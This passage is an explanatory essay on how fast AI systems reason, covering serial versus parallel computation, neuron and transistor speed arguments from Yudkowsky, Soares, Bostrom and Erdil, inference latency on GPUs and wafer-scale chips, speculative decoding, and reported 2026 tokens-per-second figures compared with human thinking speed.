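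Voting did even worse when a model had to carry out a long procedure over many turns. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared written reasoning by the open model Gemma 3 with votes among answers given without reasoning, which together used as many tokens. Voting improved accuracy only slightly and remained far less accurate than written reasoning, as one would expect if every turn depends on the result of the last.

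Other experiments found the opposite. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) asked two open reasoning models either to revise one answer 40 times or to write 10 separate solutions. For the same number of tokens, the separate solutions were much more likely to include a correct one. But someone would still have to identify the correct solution, which is easy for a proof with a checker but hard for an essay. The long chains of revisions also took more computation per token, because each new token had to be computed from more preceding text.

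When a model attempts the same problem several times, the shorter attempts can be more reliable. The method in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts several chains of reasoning, stops when the first few have finished and takes a vote among those. On maths problems it beat a standard majority vote, even when the chains ran one after another and the comparison counted every token. This doesn't prove that cutting a chain short would improve it. A chain may be long because the model made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to recover.

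The two sets of results are compatible because a long chain can have little serial depth. Someone who checks the same sum 40 times writes a lot, but no check depends on the earlier ones. Extra length helps when the new steps use the results of the old ones, as in the mazes. When a chain is already long enough for the problem, a fresh attempt is more likely than a longer chain to avoid the first attempt's mistake. Most of these experiments used fairly small open models from 2025, and a model that wastes fewer tokens might benefit more from a long chain.

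The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time. At 10 milliseconds per token, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, but ten chains of 1,000 tokens take only 10 seconds if they run side by side. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models skipped their usual long reasoning and wrote many answers in parallel, and a selection method chose one. The chosen answers were more accurate than single answers with full reasoning and arrived much sooner, which means that much of the usual delay on those problems was avoidable.

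### When the faster stepper wins

Suppose a machine takes half a second for each addition or squaring, and each of 500 people takes five seconds. To add 1,000 numbers, the machine needs about 500 seconds, but the people can add pairs simultaneously and finish in 10 rounds, or 50 seconds. To square a number 1,000 times, the machine again needs 500 seconds, but the people need 5,000, however many of them there are, because each squaring requires the result of the one before.

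A large organisation could therefore keep up with a much faster reasoner at checking 10,000 references, but not at a derivation in which each of 10,000 lines depends on the one before. Running extra copies of an AI system wouldn't speed up that derivation either. Finishing it sooner would require faster steps or a method that needs fewer of them, such as the shortcut available to someone who knows the factors of the modulus.

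The brain also works slowly but in parallel. At Yudkowsky's figure of about 200 cycles per second for neurons, a brain that recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 neural steps in a row. Perception must therefore take few sequential steps, and a brain with billions of neurons can do it well even though each neuron is slow.

Slow neurons may also have limited which methods evolution could discover. If a way of planning or recognising objects needed very little computation but 100,000 dependent steps, no animal could have used it, because at 200 steps per second each use would take more than eight minutes. A machine with fast serial hardware could take those steps in a fraction of a second, so it might reason in ways that brains never could, as well as reasoning faster in familiar ways.

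Ordinary computing has a similar trade-off between time and memory. A program that must produce the sine of an angle within two processor cycles has to look it up in an enormous table, but a program with 200 cycles can calculate it using almost no memory. Some of the brain's neurons might likewise store things that a faster system could work out when needed.

This is speculative and may not apply to every task. Image recognition, for example, might not benefit from thousands of dependent steps. Engineers haven't found a heavily serial method that rivals neural networks, but they may not have looked very hard, since they took the idea of neural networks from the brain. A machine could also combine a large parallel network with a small, fast serial processor. A language model that calls a calculator is already a crude version of this.

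## Does faster switching hardware mean faster thinking?

Processors are made of transistors, electronic switches that can turn on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If a thought is a series of events in neurons, a machine that reproduced those events electronically ought to finish the thought much sooner.

### The 10,000-times argument

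Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most careful recent version in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't assume that one switch of a transistor does the work of one spike, meaning one firing of a neuron. They suppose that reproducing a spike takes 1,000 switches in series, each of which has to wait for the one before. At a billion switches a second, the machine gets through

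10⁹ / 1,000 = 1,000,000 spikes in a row per second.

A fast neuron manages 100, so the machine is 10,000 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the figure of 1,000 very generous. The simplest electronic brain they can imagine would record only whether each neuron is firing, and fixed circuits would determine which neurons fire next. They admit that this probably leaves out too much, since spikes rise and fade at different speeds, and a brain with fixed circuits couldn't learn. So they allow hundreds of transistors to record the strength of each spike, and let that strength change 1,000 times along the spike's route, with each change depending on the last. This covers only the spike's journey. The electronic brain would also have to compute whether the neuron fires, and scientists don't agree on how many transistors that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed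 a chain of much more than a thousand switches.

The argument holds even if this number is far off. If matching one spike takes *k* switches in series, the machine is 10⁷/*k* times faster than the neuron. It is still 100 times faster when *k* is 100,000, and it loses its advantage only when *k* reaches 10 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the calculation as a point about what physics allows, using modern transistors as a lower bound. They explicitly don't predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. The calculation also isn't a forecast for language models, which don't simulate neurons. And it applies only if someone has found out how to make a computer do the right sort of computation, which is the hard part.

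### Speed superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he distinguishes three forms of superhuman intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but with greater serial speed. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, which gives it more throughput than a person. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

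Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. This is reasonable, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years without sleep. Bostrom also imagines the emulation watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, which is a slight exaggeration, since a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds and would feel like 75 minutes.

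An emulation would avoid the problem of identifying the right computations because it copies everything, including the brain's inefficiencies. An emulation of Aaryan Shukla running at 10,000 times his normal speed would still take about 1,200 times as long as Moravec's 1997 personal computer to multiply two eight-digit numbers.

Bostrom bases his case on the speed of components. In an excerpt reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he compares a neuron's peak of about 200 cycles a second with a processor's 2 billion, which is ten million times faster. He adds that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen.

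### The hundred-step rule

That limit, known as the hundred-step rule, goes back to work by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard in 1982. Like the estimate for recognising a face, it rests on the calculation that half a second leaves time for only about 100 neural steps. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) applies the rule to naming a picture and to deciding whether a sound is an English noun. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

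Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concluded that the brain can't work like a conventional computer, whose processor fetches stored instructions and carries them out in turn. Such a design would be many orders of magnitude too slow if it ran on neurons. This argument became one of the main reasons for studying neural networks. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, still say that such models were inspired in particular by the observation that large, densely connected networks can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps.

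The number of steps is only approximate, because neurons that influence each other continuously don't take turns. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) point out that a neuron may provide most of its information about a face within a few tens of milliseconds. Their mathematical analysis of a memory network with feedback suggests that this is still enough time for signals to travel back and forth between neurons.

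The rule also applies only to quick responses. Someone who spends 20 seconds multiplying 47 by 86 has time for about 4,000 neural steps in a row, or nearly 600 for each of the seven conscious steps. An emulation would have to reproduce every neural step, but a calculator can skip nearly all of them.

Feldman and Ballard's rule is awkward support for the idea that faster switches mean faster thought. Feldman and colleagues knew that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but they thought connections were the more serious problem for machines. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a component on a conventional chip rarely passed its signal to as many as six.

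### Why a gigahertz chip wrote 50 tokens a second

The researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argued against a simpler version of the argument, which compares a processor's clock rate directly with the firing rate of neurons. A commenter on the post said Yudkowsky had used that version in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

Erdil's example is the A100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies used at the time. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but any useful computation takes more than one tick. Fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, a matrix multiplication, which combines a layer's inputs with the numbers the network has learned, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. One large enough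 to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

A typical language model had around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to happen in order. The time per token was therefore at least

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens a second. Erdil says this is not far from human reading speed. The chip can work on many other texts during the same 20 milliseconds, so its throughput is much higher.

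This is a rough estimate for the hardware of its time, and it partly reflects an economic choice. If speed were all that mattered, the 200 multiplications could in principle take 4.5 microseconds each, or 0.9 milliseconds in total, which is about 1,100 tokens a second. To approach that speed, an operator would have to split the model among many chips and leave most of their capacity unused. The chips would also lose some time exchanging results.

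Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He prefers to compare throughput, and estimates that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about the same as an H100, the successor to the A100. Since a language model needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, the brain has enough capacity to run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But the 10,000-times argument is about serial speed, which throughput doesn't measure.

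By Erdil's own figures, the machine is 25 times faster, since a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and a quick human response about 500. The model's 200 multiplications per token are comparable in number to the hundred neural steps in the response, but each multiplication takes 0.1 milliseconds, while a neural step takes around 5. This advantage is far smaller than 10,000, though, and the comparison assumes that one multiplication does about as much as one round of signals between neurons, which nobody has shown. On one estimate, a single large cortical neuron does as much as a network of about eight layers. A hundred neural steps might then be equivalent to 800 layers, and the brain would do more in one quick response than a language model does in one pass.

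### Is a spike the right unit?

Erdil objected that a clock tick is too short for a useful piece of computation. One reply was that a single neural spike isn't a useful piece of thinking either. The reply is correct, so we can't tell how quickly a system thinks from its clock rate or spike rate unless we also know how many ticks or spikes a thought requires.

One could also object that a spike involves far more computation than 1,000 switches could do. An engineer who works on AI chips pointed out in the same discussion that a neuron combines about 1,000 incoming signals. In the usual simplified model, the neuron multiplies each signal by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. That takes nearly 2,000 operations, each using many transistors. But enough circuits could do all the multiplications at once and then the additions in ten rounds, like the 500 people adding a list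 of 1,000 numbers, so only 11 steps would have to happen in sequence. If each step took eight clock ticks, the neuron's work would take 88 ticks. Even if the neuron were as complicated as an eight-layer network of such units, its work would take only about 700 ticks.

So 1,000 is a plausible length for the chain, though much too low for the total amount of switching. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends only on the length of the chain, because they assume the machine has as many transistors as it needs.

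Similar reasoning applies to language models. Another participant noted that the serial depth of a matrix multiplication grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's size. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, one round of multiplications and 14 rounds of additions would be enough, taking about 120 ticks at eight ticks per round. The A100 takes over a thousand times longer because it has too few circuits to do all the operations at once and has to keep fetching numbers from memory.

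### A circuit for every connection

The engineer proposed ending this sharing by giving every connection in the network its own circuit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second at 1.755 billion clock ticks a second, so it must have around 564,000 circuits for them. GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, so a machine with a circuit for each would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. OpenAI was rumoured at the time to use 128 H100s to run each copy of GPT-4. The new machine would need over 2,400 times as much silicon as that.

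In exchange, it could be extremely fast. The engineer considered a person who reacts in 300 milliseconds. He subtracted the time signals spend in the nerves, which left 187 milliseconds, enough for 187 layers if neurons take 1,000 steps a second. To react a million times faster, the machine would have to run 187 layers in about 0.3 microseconds. At ten ticks per layer, that requires a clock rate of about 6 billion ticks a second, a few times the H100's.

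Erdil replied that signals might take too long to cross such a machine. He imagined a chip with 10¹⁵ of these circuits, which would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so if every clock tick had to reach the whole chip, the clock could run at no more than about 300 kHz. That is 300 times the engineer's rate for the brain, rather than a million times. The clock would have to be even slower if a tick needed several round trips.

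The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. The machine would have perhaps 10,000 chips connected by optical links, and each cluster of chips would handle a single layer. Every chip could keep its own fast clock. Erdil asked whether this would change the delay per token, since signals would still have to travel between chips.

It does make some difference, because a signal only has to cross one layer before the next can start. If 200 layers shared Erdil's two square kilometres equally, each would be about 100 metres across, and light can cross that distance three million times a second. His chip is also much larger than the one the engineer described. Erdil gives the area of an H100 as 1,000 square millimetres, so 310,000 of them would cover about 310 square metres, or 1.3 metres by 1.3 metres for each of 187 layers.

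Even so, light would need 0.8 microseconds to cross all 187 layers, which is more than the 0.3 microseconds available. At the H100's clock rate, the switching would take another 1.1 microseconds. So a flat machine of this size would be around 160,000 times faster than the person. Stacking the circuits would shorten the distances but make the heat harder to remove. A network the size of GPT-3 can't do everything a person can, and the engineer expected human-level intelligence to need many more connections.

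Bostrom used signal speed to argue that machines could be far larger than brains. Signals in nerves travel at up to 120 metres a second, so a brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across if a signal must get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. An electronic system could meet the same limit at the size of a dwarf planet. But a faster system would have to be smaller. To be 10,000 times faster than the brain, it would have to complete the round trip in a microsecond, which limits it to 150 metres across even if signals travel at the speed of light. At a million times faster, the limit is 1.5 metres.

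The dedicated machine is possible, but the engineer said that companies wouldn't build it because they can earn more from the same silicon and electricity with slower systems that share their circuits.

### Do machines do everything they do well faster?

Some participants in the discussion argued from experience rather than hardware. One claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than a person could. A more modest version of the claim is that once a system that learns from data reaches human level at a task, it can do that task significantly faster than people.

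Erdil's counterexample was chess in 1997, when he said an ordinary computer could play as well as the best humans only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did. Deep Blue matched Kasparov in normal games, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on commercial hardware were rated only about 2,400 to 2,500, compared with around 2,800 for Kasparov. By the Elo formula, such a program could expect to score 9% to 15% of the points against him.

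One critic disputed the example by pointing to correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. If the programs had been strong but slow, the extra time should have helped them catch up. He said it instead favoured the humans, who could pick out the important lines of play and analyse them deeply, while the number of positions the program had to examine grew rapidly. A home computer might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, so it couldn't have made good use of unlimited time.

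The two sides were answering different questions, because the critic gave the human and the machine the same extra time, whereas Erdil gave extra time only to the machine. Erdil's comparison is the relevant one here, since a slower machine is one that takes longer to produce work of the same quality. But the comparison stops being useful if the machine's time is unlimited. As others pointed out, exhaustive search would then have made a computer unbeatable at chess as soon as someone wrote down the method, even though a move would take longer than the age of the universe.

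If Erdil is right about the chess programs of 1997, they are good evidence against inferring thinking speed from clock rate. A personal computer then carried out instructions a million times faster than a neuron fires, yet it took longer than Kasparov to find moves as good as his, because it used the extra speed to examine positions that a master would never consider. One participant put the same point more optimistically, saying that faster basic operations let a machine match people with a worse algorithm.

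Chess also shows that a machine may not stay slower than humans for long. Programs on ordinary computers now beat champions at almost any time limit. Erdil accepted that machines tend to pass quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, but he thought this happens because the amount of computation they need falls rapidly, not because of their serial speed. He also thought the original claim was close to a tautology, because people don't usually say a machine can do a task until it beats the best humans at it.

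The size of the advantage also varies widely. Erdil compared a fast typist, who writes about one word a second, with a language model that writes roughly 20. At multiplying whole numbers, computers are more than ten billion times faster than people. One critic calculated that 50 tokens a second is 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what a programmer usually writes, but conceded that much of it would be routine or useless. Erdil replied that speed means little unless quality is held constant. A model with fewer layers writes faster but worse, and a calculator would count as thinking faster than GPT-4 if raw output were the only measure.

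Another participant suggested comparing times only on the hardest tasks that both the person and the machine can do. By that standard, he thought the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people. The comparison didn't apply to original research, because the models couldn't do it. This definition seems the most sensible, but it means that thinking speed has to be measured task by task and can't be inferred from clock rate.

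### From switching speed to thinking speed

The considerations about serial speed fit into one formula. Suppose a person needs *D*ₕ neural steps in a row to solve a problem, and a machine needs *D*ₘ steps of its own. If the machine's clock ticks *r* times as fast as a neuron fires, and each of its steps takes *k* ticks, then

speedup = (*r* / *k*) × (*D*ₕ / *D*ₘ).

Yudkowsky and Soares set *r* at 10 million and *k* at 1,000, and assume the machine copies the brain step for step, which makes *D*ₕ and *D*ₘ equal. On the A100, *k* was 141,000. For the chess programs of 1997, *D*ₘ was so large that the speedup was less than one.

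The clock-rate ratio gives only *r*. Because *r* is so large, it shows that machines aren't limited by the speed of neurons and could in principle take dependent steps thousands of times faster than a person. To conclude that a particular machine will think faster, we also need to know that its method produces equally good answers without vastly more steps, and that its hardware can do each step in few enough ticks.

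The last condition depends partly on money, because a machine that thinks faster must also do all the parallel work within each step faster. By Erdil's figures, one H100 can do as many operations per second as a brain. Running a brain's worth of computation at 10,000 times normal speed would therefore take 10,000 of these chips and, at 700 watts each, 7 megawatts of power. A large company could afford that, though the chips would also have to work together quickly enough on a single train of thought. But the same chips could run 10,000 minds at human speed, so for work that many minds can share, the owner would have little reason to prefer the single fast one.

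## How fast do AI systems reason now, and what sets their pace?

OpenAI offers its model GPT-5.6 Sol at several speeds. The fastest, Ultrafast, produces up to 750 tokens a second, which is up to 14 times the standard speed (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The standard service must therefore produce about 54 tokens a second, close to the 50 that Erdil estimated for an older chip. The standard service takes about 19 milliseconds per token, and Ultrafast takes about 1.3. According to Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips behind Ultrafast, both services run the same model, so the difference in speed comes from the hardware and how the operator uses it.

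### What delays a token

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and use each of them in a multiplication and an addition. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out how long each step takes. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. A single H100 chip reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so fetching them all takes 21 milliseconds. The chip can do the arithmetic, 140 billion operations, in 0.07 milliseconds, so it spends 300 times as long reading as calculating.

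An operator can use the idle circuits to serve other people. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to many users' texts before fetching the next. If *b* users share each reading, then

time per token = the larger of *M*/*B* and *b* × *F*/*C*,

where *M* is the size of the parameters in bytes, *B* is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, *F* is the number of operations per token and *C* is the number of operations the chip does per second. With up to about 300 users, each of them still gets a token every 21 milliseconds, and the cost per token falls as users join. This raises throughput enormously but does nothing for serial speed.

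To give one user faster answers, the operator can divide the parameters among several chips, so that each has less to read. But a layer usually needs four matrix multiplications in order, and after each one the chips have to combine their partial results before they can continue. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token, one after another. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, *n* chips need 2 × (√*n* − 1) microseconds for each exchange. With two bytes per parameter, the model gives these times:

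| Chips | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 11.2 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

The best number is 26. Beyond that, extra chips make the answer slower, however much the operator is willing to spend.

An earlier analysis, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2022, made it look much easier to gain speed by spending more. He considered splitting each matrix into smaller blocks and giving each chip fewer users at a time. If the blocks are half as long and half as wide, and each chip serves half as many users, a chip does an eighth of the arithmetic at half its usual efficiency, so it finishes in a quarter of the time. Each token then costs twice as much but is produced four times as fast, and the operator can repeat the process.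 Steinhardt estimated that a model like Chinchilla, which needs 160 matrix multiplications in a row, could produce a token in 0.7 milliseconds on A100 chips, or about 1,400 a second.

He allowed only a microsecond or two per multiplication for network delays between chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's model by its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, identifies these delays as a critical bottleneck. One standard method of combining results takes at least 30 microseconds on a machine with eight H100s, even for a single byte. At that rate, the 320 exchanges in Llama 3 70B would take 9.6 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about 100 tokens a second even if its other work took no time.

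The full version of Erdil's model assumes a quicker method, with a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds, and adds 4 microseconds for starting each multiplication. These delays explain why new chips have increased speed so little. The model predicts that Llama 3 70B can produce at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100, although the H100 does arithmetic about eight times as fast as the V100.

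The simple version gives two rules of thumb. First, speed falls with the square root of a model's size. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at about 400 tokens a second. From that figure, the rule predicts 135 tokens a second for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion, which is roughly what providers achieved. Second, speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed, so doubling memory speed gives 26% more tokens a second.

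A network's shape also affects its speed. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the time a single forward pass takes, because each layer must wait for the previous one to finish. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of parameters but adds only about 60% to the delay, because more chips can share the work of a wider layer.

### Chips that keep the parameters close

An ordinary AI chip stores a model's parameters in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras instead makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer and spreads 44 gigabytes of memory among its 900,000 cores. Together, the cores can read 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so several wafers each hold a group of consecutive layers, and each wafer passes its result to the next. These few transfers replace many of the exchanges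 that a cluster of ordinary chips would need.

Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* describes an Amazon system, available to selected customers since 1 December 2026, in which one chip reads the user's request and another writes the answer. A model can read all the tokens of a request at once, so reading mainly takes arithmetic, which Amazon's existing Trainium3 chip does well. The model writes one token at a time, at a rate that depends on memory speed, so Amazon uses a new chip with built-in memory for writing. Amazon says its programming model, Ergo, writes over 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together.

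The chip company Taalas goes further and builds the model into the silicon, a small step towards the machine with a circuit for every connection. Its HC1 chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at over 17,000 tokens a second for each user. That is over 40 times as fast as the 2024 service for a Llama model of that size, but the model is tiny by current standards, and running a different one would presumably require a new chip.

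Ordinary GPUs, the chip type that includes the A100 and H100, have also become much faster at this. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, says that OpenAI's larger model Astra runs up to eight times as fast as its standard service on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Part of the gain comes from software that OpenAI improved with help from its own models. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports a rise from 596 to 848 tokens a second in about a month on the same rack of Nvidia hardware. Both figures are for a single session, so they measure serial speed.

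Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports the most surprising GPU result. Xiaomi and its partner TileRT claim over 1,000 tokens a second for a model with a trillion parameters on a standard server with eight GPUs. Eight H100s would take 38 milliseconds to read a trillion one-byte parameters, so a model that used every parameter in each pass and produced one token per pass would write only 26 tokens a second. Newer GPUs have faster memory, but nowhere near 40 times faster. If the claim is right, each token must use only a small share of the parameters, or each pass must produce several tokens. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a share of their parameters for each token because they send it through only a few of their many sub-networks.

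### Speeds reported for 2026

The fast services began with a smaller programming model, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), that runs at over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a cheaper way to increase speed, a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard rate. Using speeds from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. These ratios imply speeds of about 68 and 150 tokens a second for the two Anthropic models.

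| Model and service | Hardware | Date | Tokens per second | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | OpenAI's standard service | August 2026 | about 54 | calculated from OpenAI's claim |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's service | August 2026 | about 68 | calculated from Er's comparison |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | OpenAI's Fast service | July 2026 | up to about 134 | calculated from OpenAI's claims |
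| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | Anthropic's service | August 2026 | about 150 | calculated from Er's comparison |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras wafers | August 2026 | up to 750 | OpenAI (vendor) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | November 2026 | 848 | test reported by EconoTimes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras wafers | February 2026 | over 1,000 | OpenAI (vendor) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | eight GPUs | June 2026 | over 1,000 | Xiaomi (vendor) |
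| Ergo | Amazon Trainium3SR | December 2026 | up to 2,200 | Amazon (vendor) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | undated | over 17,000 | Taalas (vendor) |

Most of the high figures come from companies that sell the model or the chip, and those given as "up to" describe the best case rather than what a customer usually gets. The models also differ widely in size and ability, so the table does not rank hardware. Astra's Ultrafast service is missing because Harris gives its speed only as eight times that of the standard service. If Astra's standard service were as fast as Sol's, Ultrafast would produce about 430 tokens a second.

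The price of speed seems to rise faster than Steinhardt's rule would suggest. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic charges twice as much for the fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2, which is up to 2.5 times as fast as normal. Under Steinhardt's rule, doubling the cost should make the model four times as fast. Prices include profit and reflect demand, though, so they are only a rough guide to what the speed costs Anthropic.

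### More than one token per pass

A standard model runs once for every token, but operators can reduce the number of runs by guessing several tokens ahead, usually with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. Checking is quick because the drafted tokens are already available, so the large model can process them in parallel and read its parameters only once.

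The check exactly preserves the large model's output probabilities. Suppose the small model gives the word "cat" a 50% chance of coming next, while the large model gives it 30%. The small model drafts "cat" half the time, and the system keeps it with a probability of 30/50, or 60%. "Cat" then gets through 30% of the time, which matches the large model. The system always keeps a drafted word if the large model gives it a higher probability than the small model does. When the system rejects a word, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the words to which the small model gave too low a probability, which raises their chances to match the large model's.

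If the system accepts each token with probability *α*, independently of the others, a draft of *γ* tokens yields on average

*V* = (1 − *α*^*γ*) / (1 − *α*)

tokens per round. Erdil found that *α* was typically between 0.7 and 0.9 for Llama models. With an *α* of 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, *V* is about 3.4. Suppose a pass takes 20 milliseconds in the large model and 2 in the small one. A round then takes 20 + 5 × 2 = 30 milliseconds, or about 9 per token instead of 20.

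Erdil calculates that speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33. Llama 3 70B improves less, from 69 to 95 tokens a second, as expected when the small model that drafts its tokens is closer to it in size. These figures are predictions for well-run services on H100s, not measurements, but Erdil argues that providers could not have offered the speeds they did for the 70B model without this or a similar technique.

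Guessing ahead doesn't remove serial depth. Nobody can guess the intermediate results of 1,000 repeated squarings without doing the squarings. If helpers could, other people could check all the guesses at the same time, and the task would take one step. Likewise, speculative decoding saves time on predictable text, such as the end of a common phrase or a line of routine code, but saves little where the next token depends on a calculation the small model can't do. Reasoning through a hard problem presumably involves more of those tokens than writing a polite email.

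Diffusion language models such as DiffusionGemma revise a whole block of tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A model that finishes a 256-token block in 32 rounds produces an average of eight tokens per round. Each round takes more arithmetic than generating a single token, but a chip serving one user has plenty of capacity for that. The time saved depends on the number of rounds. A diffusion model can write an easy passage in very few, but for a chain of dependent steps, as in a hard sudoku, it needs enough rounds to do them in order. Unlike speculative decoding, diffusion doesn't guarantee text as good as a standard model's.

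### How fast is that in human terms?

At three quarters of a word per token, Ultrafast produces

750 × 0.75 × 60 ≈ 34,000 words per minute.

People speak at about 150 words a minute. Ultrafast is about 225 times as fast as that, and the standard service, at about 2,400 words a minute, is 16 times as fast as speech.

Speech may be a poor measure of thinking speed, because people can think faster than they can talk. Steinhardt used an estimate of 380 words a minute for human thought, which is close to how fast people can read or follow sped-up speech. By that measure, Ultrafast is 89 times as fast as a person and the standard service is about six times as fast. But the 380 words are only the fragments that come to mind, and the same thoughts written out as full sentences would come to about 4,200 words a minute. Ultrafast is only eight times as fast as that, and the standard service is slower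 than a person.

The number of words per token is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspected that a token amounted to only half to two thirds of a word. At half a word per token, all these ratios fall by a third.

A fair comparison also has to account for how many words a model and a person use to solve the same problem. Models tend to check results repeatedly, follow false leads at length and spell out steps that a person would skip. Suppose a model writes 15,000 tokens, or about 11,000 words, on a problem that a person can solve in a fifth as many words. At 380 words a minute, the person takes nearly six minutes. Ultrafast takes 20 seconds, so it solves this problem 18 times as fast, even though it produces words 89 times as fast.

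Then there are pauses. For its tests of Codex-Spark, OpenAI estimated the duration of a task as

output tokens / writing speed + input tokens / reading speed + tool time + network time.

Tool time is the time the model spends waiting for other programs, such as tests of code it has written. If the tools in the example take 20 seconds, and the person has to wait for them too, the person needs about 375 seconds and Ultrafast needs 40, which makes Ultrafast about nine times faster. The standard service needs 300 seconds, only slightly less than the person. The numbers in this example are invented, but real pauses have a similar effect. In Cerebras's tests, Ultrafast completed whole tasks only 5.6 to 6.9 times faster than the standard service.

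The number of tokens a model needs isn't fixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra got better results in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens. Halving the tokens saves as much writing time as doubling the writing speed, but tokens per second doesn't measure that saving.

#### Why a token is not a unit of thought

Tokens are pieces of text, and pieces of the same length can take very different amounts of thinking. When a model answers a question about the spider's legs with "8", it may work out an unstated step in the single pass that produces that token, yet use 20 tokens on a polite introduction to the answer. If a large model accepts 80% of the tokens drafted by a much smaller one, the smaller model could have supplied most of the text, which suggests that the difficult decisions are concentrated in the rest.

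The amount of computation per token also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 405B does about 50 times as many operations for each token as Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas's chip therefore produces over 300 times as many tokens a second as GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service, but the smaller model it runs can't solve many of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol can, so it doesn't think 300 times as fast.

Developers could change a model's tokens per second by redefining the tokens. If a model had a larger vocabulary, in which common phrases or whole commands were single tokens, it might write the same program in half as many tokens. It could then finish sooner even while producing fewer tokens per second.

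### Trading quality for speed

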